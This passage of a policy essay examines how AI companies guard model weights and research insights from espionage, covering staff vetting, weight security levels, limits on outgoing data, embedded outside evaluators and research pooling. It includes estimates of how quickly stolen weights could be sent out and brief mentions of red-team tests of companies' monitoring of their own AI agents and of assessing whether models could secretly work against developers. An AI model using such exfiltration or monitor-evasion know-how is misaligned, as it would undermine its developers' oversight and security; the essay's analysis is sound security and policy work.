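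In June 2026 the government went much further. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter contained no details of the security concern, according to the company's statement in Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for all customers. Its own foreign employees lost access too. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Anthropic has since warned investors that similar orders could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

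### What discrimination law forbids

US law generally prevents an AI company from avoiding these problems by hiring only Americans. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum or, in most cases, permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Someone on a temporary work visa doesn't have that protection, so an employer may generally decline to sponsor visas.

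Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination based on national origin, including against visa holders. A company would risk a lawsuit if it sponsored visas for Indian and French researchers but refused to sponsor Chinese ones, or if it gave Chinese-American citizens less access than their colleagues because of their ancestry.

Both laws make exceptions. An employer may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, and Title VII exempts certain posts for which the government demands a security clearance. This is another reason a company can't reach RAND's level 5 alone, because that level reserves the most sensitive insights for people cleared by a single country, such as cleared Americans. A private employer that imposed this rule without a government requirement could be breaking the law.

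The rocket company SpaceX shows how an employer can misread the export rules. In August 2023 the Justice Department accused it of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refusing to consider them between 2018 and 2022. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department said the law treats refugees and people with asylum the same as those two groups. It also said that SpaceX had knowingly hired only one person with asylum among more than 10,000 recruits.

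No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. A federal judge in Texas halted the case in November 2023 because SpaceX had argued that the administrative judge assigned to hear it held that position unconstitutionally, and the department dropped the case in February 2025. The government now seems less interested in enforcing the statute, but the statute hasn't changed, so an AI company that copied SpaceX's old hiring rule would be relying on the government not to sue. NDTV reports that Coxon contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic with SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it joined SpaceX) because of SpaceXAI's strict checks and limits on foreign staff.

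### What suspicion has cost

American universities provide the best evidence on what happens when a country treats a group of researchers as suspects. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. But many of its cases against academics alleged only that they had hidden Chinese funding or posts, and several collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

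Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42% were afraid to do research, and 61% had thought about leaving. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Scientists who were afraid may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

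The team also tracked departures through the addresses on scientists' papers. More than 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than in 2020. These counts can't separate the effect of the investigations from the effects of the pandemic or better salaries in China.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the cause. It uses CVs and publication records to compare changes in the careers and output of ethnically Chinese researchers with those of other researchers as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases, many went to other English-speaking countries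 instead. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6% relative to the comparison group.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024). They studied the output of more than 100,000 American scientists around 2018, when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating links with China. Output fell among scientists who had worked with Chinese partners, relative to those who had worked with partners in other countries. The gap was larger when they gave more weight to influential papers.

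If researchers from China do 38% of the leading work in American AI, a fall of 2% to 6% in their output would reduce the total by about 1% to 2%. That would be a small loss if the security measures worked, and well below the 10% that Aschenbrenner was prepared to accept. The lost recruits are a bigger problem, because the country loses a whole career's work from each student who never comes. The effects at AI companies might also differ from those at universities, since company researchers don't depend on federal grants but can change employers more easily.

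### China's restrictions on its own researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were also telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that American authorities would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met.

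The Information, an American technology publication, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither includes the number of people restricted.

If the reports are accurate, some Chinese researchers already live under rules like those of RAND's levels 4 and 5. An American company can't impose such rules the way a state can, because its employees are free to resign. The rules also have disadvantages for China. Researchers who can't attend conferences abroad hear less about other people's work, and the prospect of losing their passports may persuade some Chinese researchers in America not to go home.

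### Vetting individuals or excluding a nationality

There is a serious case for considering nationality when vetting staff. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and Chinese officials can pressure an employee's parents in Shanghai far more easily than parents in Ohio. An American company will also struggle to verify the history of someone who has spent most of their life in China.

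Other employees can be just as useful to a spy. A ban on Chinese staff would have kept out Ding but not Alfozan. Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, was born in New York. A network of fake consulting and recruitment firms linked to a Chinese technology company has courted former US officials and AI researchers, according to an analyst cited in FEDagent's *Worries Grow that Laid Off Feds are Prime Targets to Become Spies*.

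The more likely a group is to leak compared with other staff, the more excluding it reduces the risk. The company in the earlier example has 1,000 informed staff, an average leak rate of 0.1% a year and a 63% chance of at least one leak. Suppose 380 of those staff come from China. The table shows the chance of a leak if the company removes all 380 and either replaces them with people who pose the same risk as the remaining staff or leaves the posts empty.

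| How much likelier Chinese staff are to leak | Chance of a leak with replacements | Chance of a leak with posts left empty |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 63% | 46% |
| Twice as likely | 52% | 36% |
| Five times as likely | 33% | 22% |
| Ten times as likely | 20% | 13% |

If individual vetting halved everyone's risk, the chance of a leak would fall to 39% without excluding anyone because of their origin. Excluding and replacing the Chinese staff would reduce it further only if they were more than about 3.6 times as likely to leak as their colleagues. Nobody has measured that ratio, or how much vetting reduces the risk. The ratio would also change under a ban, because an intelligence service that could no longer use Chinese employees would try harder to recruit the others.

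The empty posts in the last column would mean fewer insights. If a group's insights grow with the square root of its size, as in the earlier example, cutting it from 1,000 people to 620 would reduce them by 21%. Equally good replacements would prevent that loss, but they would be hard to find because people from China make up more than a third of the field's best researchers. Many of those excluded would take their skills and everything they remembered to Chinese companies.

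Just Security argues that staff should be vetted in proportion to their access. Most employees would only have their legal status checked and their names compared with official lists of banned persons. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons tests would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, business interests there and continuing contact with those countries' officials. The military export rules already require questions about such contacts in some cases, and treat them as better evidence of risk than nationality alone. The few people who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face continuous checks on their finances and foreign ties.

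Individual vetting would still affect Chinese researchers more than others, since they are more likely to have family and former colleagues in China. But it would give each of them a chance to pass, and it would also cover Americans with unexplained debts. It costs more per person than a ban, so it is practical only if the company gives few people the most dangerous access.

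## Letting people use or test a model without copying it

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without having a copy of the model. They type a question, OpenAI's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. A company can give its own researchers and outside testers the same kind of access, so that thousands of people can use a model that very few could copy.

Giving outsiders a copy of a model is much riskier. Nevo and colleagues count one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. The French company Mistral gave an early customer a copy of one of its models, and in early 2024 it said that an employee of that customer had leaked it.

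### Guarding the weights

RAND's earlier scale, for weights, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. Its basic measure is central storage. At level 2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, encrypts them and monitors every copy. Someone who steals a laptop then gets no weights, and the company has fewer places to guard. But central storage doesn't stop people with permission to log in to those servers, and Nevo and colleagues consider insiders one of the biggest risks at this level. It also prevents researchers from running the model on their own machines. The company can't take the servers completely offline, because customers expect the model to be available all the time.

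At level 3, even authorised users reach the weights only through a narrow interface, which is software that accepts a few kinds of request and has no command for copying the file. A researcher can query the model or start an approved kind of fine-tuning and gets back only the result, which is enough for most jobs. An attacker can still look for a bug in the interface, so its code should be short and simple. A user can also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, so level 3 limits how many queries each account can make. The interface mostly hinders researchers who study a model's inner workings or invent new ways to run it, because they need kinds of access that nobody planned for. They can do some of this work on smaller models that need less protection.

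A few tasks require the weights themselves, such as moving them to a new data centre. Level 3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations like this. Suppose 50 staff could each copy the weights alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of trying to steal them in a given year (the invented rate from earlier). The chance that at least one tries is 4.9%. If every copy needs two of the 50, a theft would take two thieves, and the chance that there are at least two is 0.12%. That protection disappears if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if a thief convinces an honest colleague that the copy is routine. Staff also have to wait for an approver, which matters much more for something they do every hour than for a rare operation.

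Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine could read them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The weights stay encrypted in the machine's main memory, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The company's systems release the decryption key only after the chip proves which software it is running, by signing a digital fingerprint of that software with a secret key the manufacturer built in. If anyone has altered the software, the fingerprint won't match and the weights stay encrypted.

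RAND adds confidential computing at level 4, "when available". It is most useful when the model runs on machines that belong to someone else, such as a cloud provider or a customer. It doesn't help if the approved software has a bug that leaks the weights, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from chips that support it, especially when they had physical access to the machine. Engineers also lose some of their usual debugging tools, which read memory, and any change to the software must be approved again.

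### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are hard to steal partly because they are large. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that holds them. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

Sending a one-terabyte model file at one megabit per second takes about 93 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, it takes 2.2 hours. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the 93 days to 23.

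The slow connection is still fast enough for many people to use the model, because text takes up little data. Models write in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and each takes about 32 bits to send. One megabit per second therefore carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for around 600 people to receive 50 tokens per second each.

A product with a million simultaneous users would need to send out much more data, 1.6 gigabits per second across all the company's servers. A thief who controlled every server could take a different piece of the file from each and have the whole model in under an hour and a half. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect a small research system much better than a public product. To protect a public product, the company also has to stop an attacker from controlling many servers at once.

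The same limits are useless for protecting insights. A page describing a training method has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and crosses the one-megabit connection in about a fortieth of a second. Dean thought a month's most important research would fit in ten kilobytes, which would take less than a tenth of a second. To delay that single page by 93 days, the company would have to slow the connection to one bit every five and a half minutes, and nobody could use the model at that speed.

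Guarding the weights helps protect insights a little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so their scale for insights assumes that a company has already secured its models to a suitable level.

### How secure the companies are

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights and had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that store them. It did not claim that these measures would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

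No company has published an independent assessment of its position on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting model weights, the speaker gave a personal estimate because the companies don't state their levels. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fall short of level 2.

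METR, a non-profit evaluator, has come closest to providing an outside check. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, done with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. The tests mainly concerned how well the companies monitor their own AI agents, so they provide little evidence about whether a spy could take the weights, but they show that outsiders can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed.

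The requirements for Level 5, RAND's top level, are still being drafted. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets requirements for AI data centres and says that such standards must take productivity into account and be easy to update.

### What evaluators used to get

Outside evaluators are a difficult case because a company wants them to find out whether its model is dangerous, but not how it was made. Until recently, most evaluators worked by sending queries to the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the version it planned to release.

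For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). It had this access over the internet, so it didn't need the weights. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account before publication.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in the year for a study of the risks from agents the companies use themselves. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

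Evaluators can learn a lot about a model's behaviour by querying it, but not what happened during its training or whether the company follows its own safety rules. For that they need records, code and conversations with staff, which can also reveal the company's methods.

Evaluators can also become targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to query public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they got nothing sensitive. But OpenAI (2026) explained that month that it sometimes gives outside testers models with lowered safeguards. A spy who broke into a tester's account might therefore be able to use a more dangerous version than the public can.

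### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". In its own principles for assessors, published ten days later, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

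By early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

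Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is closer to the original promise. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model designs. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share them after an internal review when the need is great enough.

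Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company they assess.

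OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the assessment, the organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe most of the limits in the table.

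| Evaluator | Team and time | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No model designs, customer data or privileged material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to and can withhold information |
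| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run; a second, broader assessment is not yet final |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

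### What an evaluator could give away

An evaluator who reads source code may see a training method in full. Training data shows what the company considers worth teaching, and a series of checkpoints shows how much each stage of training helped. Written answers can also help a rival. When METR reviewed Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, it read a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's account relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Such material need not explain how to train a model, but it could show a foreign company which approaches are working.

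Companies can limit what evaluators take by having them work in a secure room in the company's building, on its computers, where they can't connect their own devices or send files out. OpenAI's protocols include such an on-site environment. This stops evaluators from carrying off code or thousands of transcripts, though they can still remember ideas.

Supervised queries further limit what evaluators see. An evaluator might write a program that searches a million training records for attempts to disable a safeguard, and a company employee would run it and return only the number of matches and a few examples. The evaluator then learns little about how the company trained the model. But this works only for questions the evaluator thought to ask, and the company learns what the evaluator suspects.

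Finally, the company reads a draft of the evaluator's report and removes secrets before the public, including foreign governments, can see it. Evaluators could still share what they know in other ways, so companies add confidentiality agreements and restrictions on other work. OpenAI's protocols require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods, which presumably delay a move to a rival until some of what they learned is out of date.

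Evaluators also restrict information among their own staff. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to withheld from most staff. Its team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR has worked with four of the leading American companies, so without internal barriers, a foreign intelligence service that recruited one METR employee might learn something about all four.

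The risk that six evaluators add depends on how many people already know the secret. If 1,000 employees know it, the evaluators raise the yearly chance of a leak from 63.2% to 63.5% at the invented rate. Even if each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the chance would rise only to 65.4%. But if only 40 employees know the secret, six evaluators who are ten times as likely to leak would raise the chance from 3.9% to 9.5%. So a company has a fair argument for withholding a closely held model design, but a weak one for withholding something that any of its engineers can look up.

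### Whether the restrictions weaken the findings

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much access can matter. The Indian Express reported that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but noticed gaps in the data and spent six days there over three visits, getting a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to draw conclusions from incomplete records.

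According to Mother Jones, even with six days, the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. More time on site would have helped without exposing any new kind of secret.

Critics of OpenAI's November programme object particularly to its limits on conversation. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other staff and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation.

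Suppose five of a company's 100 safety staff know about a problem. An evaluator who interviews ten of the staff at random has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of those five. If the company picks the ten, the chance could be zero, even if nobody means to hide the problem, because managers tend to put forward people who know the official account. An employee with a complaint is also unlikely to raise it if the company will know about the conversation in advance.

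Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' honest mistakes. It also lets the company block a true statement that Apollo cannot prove independently, although Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

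According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired over their contact with an outside researcher say the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They are not neutral, but they know how OpenAI works with outsiders. Their dismissal could make other employees cautious about talking to even approved assessors.

Evaluators may also hold back because they depend on companies for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face hack, but said they took into account the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents when deciding what to write and redact. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

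The companies have reason to limit access, because a foreign intelligence service would want to recruit someone who can read their code and Slack channels. But Anthropic has the same worry and still gave METR about the same access as its own risk assessors, so OpenAI's much tighter terms are hard to justify by security alone. Withholding less would also make the evaluators' reports easier to trust, because readers can't judge whether a redacted passage would have changed the conclusion and have to take the evaluator's word for it.

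## Pooling research between companies

Pooling research would require an AI company to share more of its secrets with more people than an outside evaluation does, because the partner company's researchers would need to use the secrets, not just judge them.

The partners could save a lot of work, because rival AI companies repeat one another's experiments, much as teams in separate compartments do. They could also combine their computing power, so that two companies that can each afford a $1 billion training run could carry out one costing $2 billion. Effective computing power has been growing more than tenfold a year, so doubling it equals less than four months of normal growth. The partners would gain this only once, but the American lead over China is only about four to eight months.

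Safety work is easier to share than most research. A company that shows a rival how to stop a model from helping with biological weapons gives away little of what it sells, and an accident at any company could lead to new laws that restrict them all.

| Form of pooling | What a partner learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | Who is attacking, and how | The Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 |
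| Joint tests | How a model behaves, and how its rival tests models | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
| Shared methods | Selected insights | Research consortia in the chip industry |
| Merger | Everything the other company knows | Google's two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, in 2023 |
| National project | Everything that all the companies know | The Manhattan Project |

### Threat reports

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by leading American AI companies. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member may use what it receives only to make AI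 safer or more secure, for example by creating training data to fix a known safety gap.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The Forum says this has improved members' safety and security, but it has an interest in saying so and offers no measurements. The exchange also gives spies something new to steal, because a spy who obtained the jailbreaks could try them on every member's models.

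In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a research institute in Washington, treats the plan as publicly announced.

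The three companies have good reason to work together on this, because a copier blocked by one can move to another, and a large campaign may target all three. If, for illustration, each company had an independent 50% chance of noticing such a campaign, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would notice it and could warn the others. The warning would only need to describe the suspicious accounts and what they asked, so it would reveal almost nothing about how the companies build their models.

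Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, gave Congress a further reason in June 2026. He argued in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that distillation passes on a model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, criminals and other governments can use those abilities too.

### What competition law allows

American competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and the authorities are wary of companies exchanging information they would need to do either. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices, as FDD explains.

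Sharing evidence of distillation comes close to that exception, because a company may have to share a lot of data about its users to show how large a copying campaign is, and a rival could use the same data to set its prices. FDD thinks this uncertainty has made the companies cautious. It wants the two agencies to issue new advice and Congress to amend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover AI companies explicitly. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on competition law, export controls, and whether the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

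In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies could share information about threats with one another and the government. In February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for setting it up. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because companies take time to trust a new one.

US antitrust law is fairly lenient toward joint research. Under a 1984 statute, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically. Partners who notify the government of their venture also face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit. A merger between two of the leading AI companies would meet much more resistance because it would remove a competitor.

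### Joint tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through the API that OpenAI sells to developers. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the tests, but neither needed the other's weights or code.

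Anthropic tested OpenAI's models by having a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests, including requests for advice on terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether models invent facts.

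Both companies gained from seeing tests they had not designed. Anthropic's tests covered some unusual situations that OpenAI had prioritized less, and Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team could think of every test worth running. The companies gave up very little. Each learned how its rival tests models, but both published their results, and Anthropic was already preparing to release many of its testing tools.

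The limited access also made the results less precise. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had searched for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, so these conversations may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required a model's private reasoning. Companies have good reason to withhold that text from rivals, since it would be valuable for distillation.

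### When sharing methods increases research

A company can share its model's capabilities without revealing how it made the model, for instance by letting a partner distil it into a smaller one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes such authorised distillation from hostile distillation. But partners who want to improve each other's next models have to share insights into how they make them.

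Economists have long studied when rivals should do research together. The standard model is by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two companies sell the same product, and each does research to cut its costs. Part of the benefit of each company's research, β, spills over to the other. If β is 0, the other company learns nothing, and if β is 1, its costs fall by just as much. With research x₁ and x₂, and a starting cost of A per unit, the first company's cost is

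c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂.

The first company's profit from sales rises with a − 2c₁ + c₂, where a measures how much customers are willing to pay. It gains from cutting its own cost and loses when its rival's cost falls. Substituting the costs gives

a − A + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂.

The last term is the effect of the rival's research on the first company. The research makes the rival a stronger competitor but also lowers the first company's costs through the spillover. If β is more than a half, the first company gains overall.

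A company that plans its research alone ignores the effect on its rival's profits. Two rivals that plan research together but still compete for customers take that effect into account. They do more research than they would separately when the spillover β is above a half. They do less when it is below a half, because joint planning then mostly lets them agree not to outdo each other.

Spillovers among American AI companies are probably large, because researchers move freely between them and the companies often find similar methods. That favours joint research. But a leak to a Chinese company is different from a spillover between partners, because the partners don't share in the Chinese company's profits.

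Suppose the equations include a third company that does no research but receives a share φ of the benefit of the other two companies' research. The first company's profit then rises with a − 3c₁ + c₂ + c₃, and the effect of its partner's research on that expression becomes 3β − 1 − φ. Joint planning increases research only if β is greater than (1 + φ)/3. This threshold is a third if nothing leaks to the outsider and two-thirds if everything does. With β = 0.6, joint planning would increase research if the outsider got half the benefit but reduce it if the outsider got 90%.

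The model includes only the partners' profits. A government that fears what China might do with better AI has another reason to care about φ. The model also treats φ as fixed, but pooling would probably raise it because more staff would know about the research.

### Research consortia in the chip industry

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japan formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, which received about $100 million a year from the US government. *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, 1996) compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that the consortium led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year.

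The cut in spending by SEMATECH's members fits the idea that they stopped duplicating one another's work, but it does not show that chips improved faster. AI companies compete so closely that they would probably spend any savings on more research, but SEMATECH's members evidently kept much of theirs.

SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to reveal the processes that gave them an advantage. Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research*, describe how the consortium turned instead to improving the equipment that all its members bought from suppliers. AI companies could similarly work together on secure chips or tools for monitoring agents, while keeping their training methods to themselves.

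Japan has had many more consortia. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998) found that companies that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Their *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) counted members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when they did basic research and when members had more to learn from one another. They did somewhat worse when members competed for the same customers, although that evidence was weaker.

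These findings give reasons both for and against pooling AI research. The leading companies could learn a lot from one another, but they sell very similar products, and much of their most valuable research is close to a product. A consortium would be most likely to succeed at basic research, such as how to understand what happens inside a model. The chip studies measured what members gained but not what outsiders learned, so they can't show whether the gains would survive leaks.

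### A merger of two companies

Suppose two AI companies with 500 informed staff each merge and let all 1,000 people know everything. Assume that research speed grows as the number of researchers to the power of 0.4, so doubling the staff makes research 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32 times as fast. Assume also the earlier leak rate of 0.1% a year for each person. Neither the exponent nor the leak rate comes from measurements.

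As in the first section's example, merging raises the yearly risk of a leak from 39% to 63%. Let L be the share of the lead that a leak would destroy. Each company's score is its speed multiplied by the share of the lead it can expect to keep. A separate company scores 1 − 0.39L, and the merged company scores 1.32 × (1 − 0.63L), which is higher only if L is less than about 72%.

The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions. Merging is worthwhile if a leak would destroy less of the lead than the limit shown.

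| Speed-up from merging | 0.01% leak rate | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times (power of 0.2) | Always pays | 45% | 41% | 67% |
| 1.32 times (power of 0.4) | Always pays | 72% | 63% | 81% |
| 1.41 times (power of 0.5) | Always pays | 83% | 70% | 85% |

Merging adds the most risk when the leak rate is moderate. If leaks are rare, doubling the staff hardly changes the risk. If they are common, the companies would probably have leaked without merging. At a rate of 0.5% a year, for example, a separate company already has a 92% chance of a leak.

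The damage from a leak depends on what gets out. If the lead came from ten equally useful insights, leaking one would erase about a tenth of it, and merging would be worthwhile under every assumption in the table. A hacker who copied all the code and research notes might destroy nearly all of the lead in methods, and merging would then be worthwhile only if leaks were very rare.

Keeping companies separate also protects the country in the same way as compartments within a company, because each leak exposes only one company's secrets. With two separate companies, there is a 63% chance that at least one leaks in a given year and a 15% chance that both do. If they merged without internal barriers, a single leaker could give away all the secrets of both.

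Staying separate protects secrets less if the companies know the same things, because a spy then needs to succeed at only one of them. If they have half their secrets in common, the chance of losing one of those is already 63% before the merger, and only the other half is safer while the companies stay separate. Merging is then worthwhile in the main example even if a leak would destroy almost the whole lead. The leading companies may well have that much in common, since competent researchers often reach the same answers, but nobody outside the companies can check.

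The companies could also pool research through a small group. If each chose 25 people to learn the other's secrets, 525 people would know each secret instead of 500, and the risk of a leak would rise from 39% to 41%. Research would have to speed up by 2.5% to make up for this, even if a leak would destroy the entire lead. The 50 people who know both companies' secrets might miss useful ways to combine them that only the specialists would spot. But the companies would get some of the benefits of a merger with a small fraction of the added risk.

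### Help from the US government

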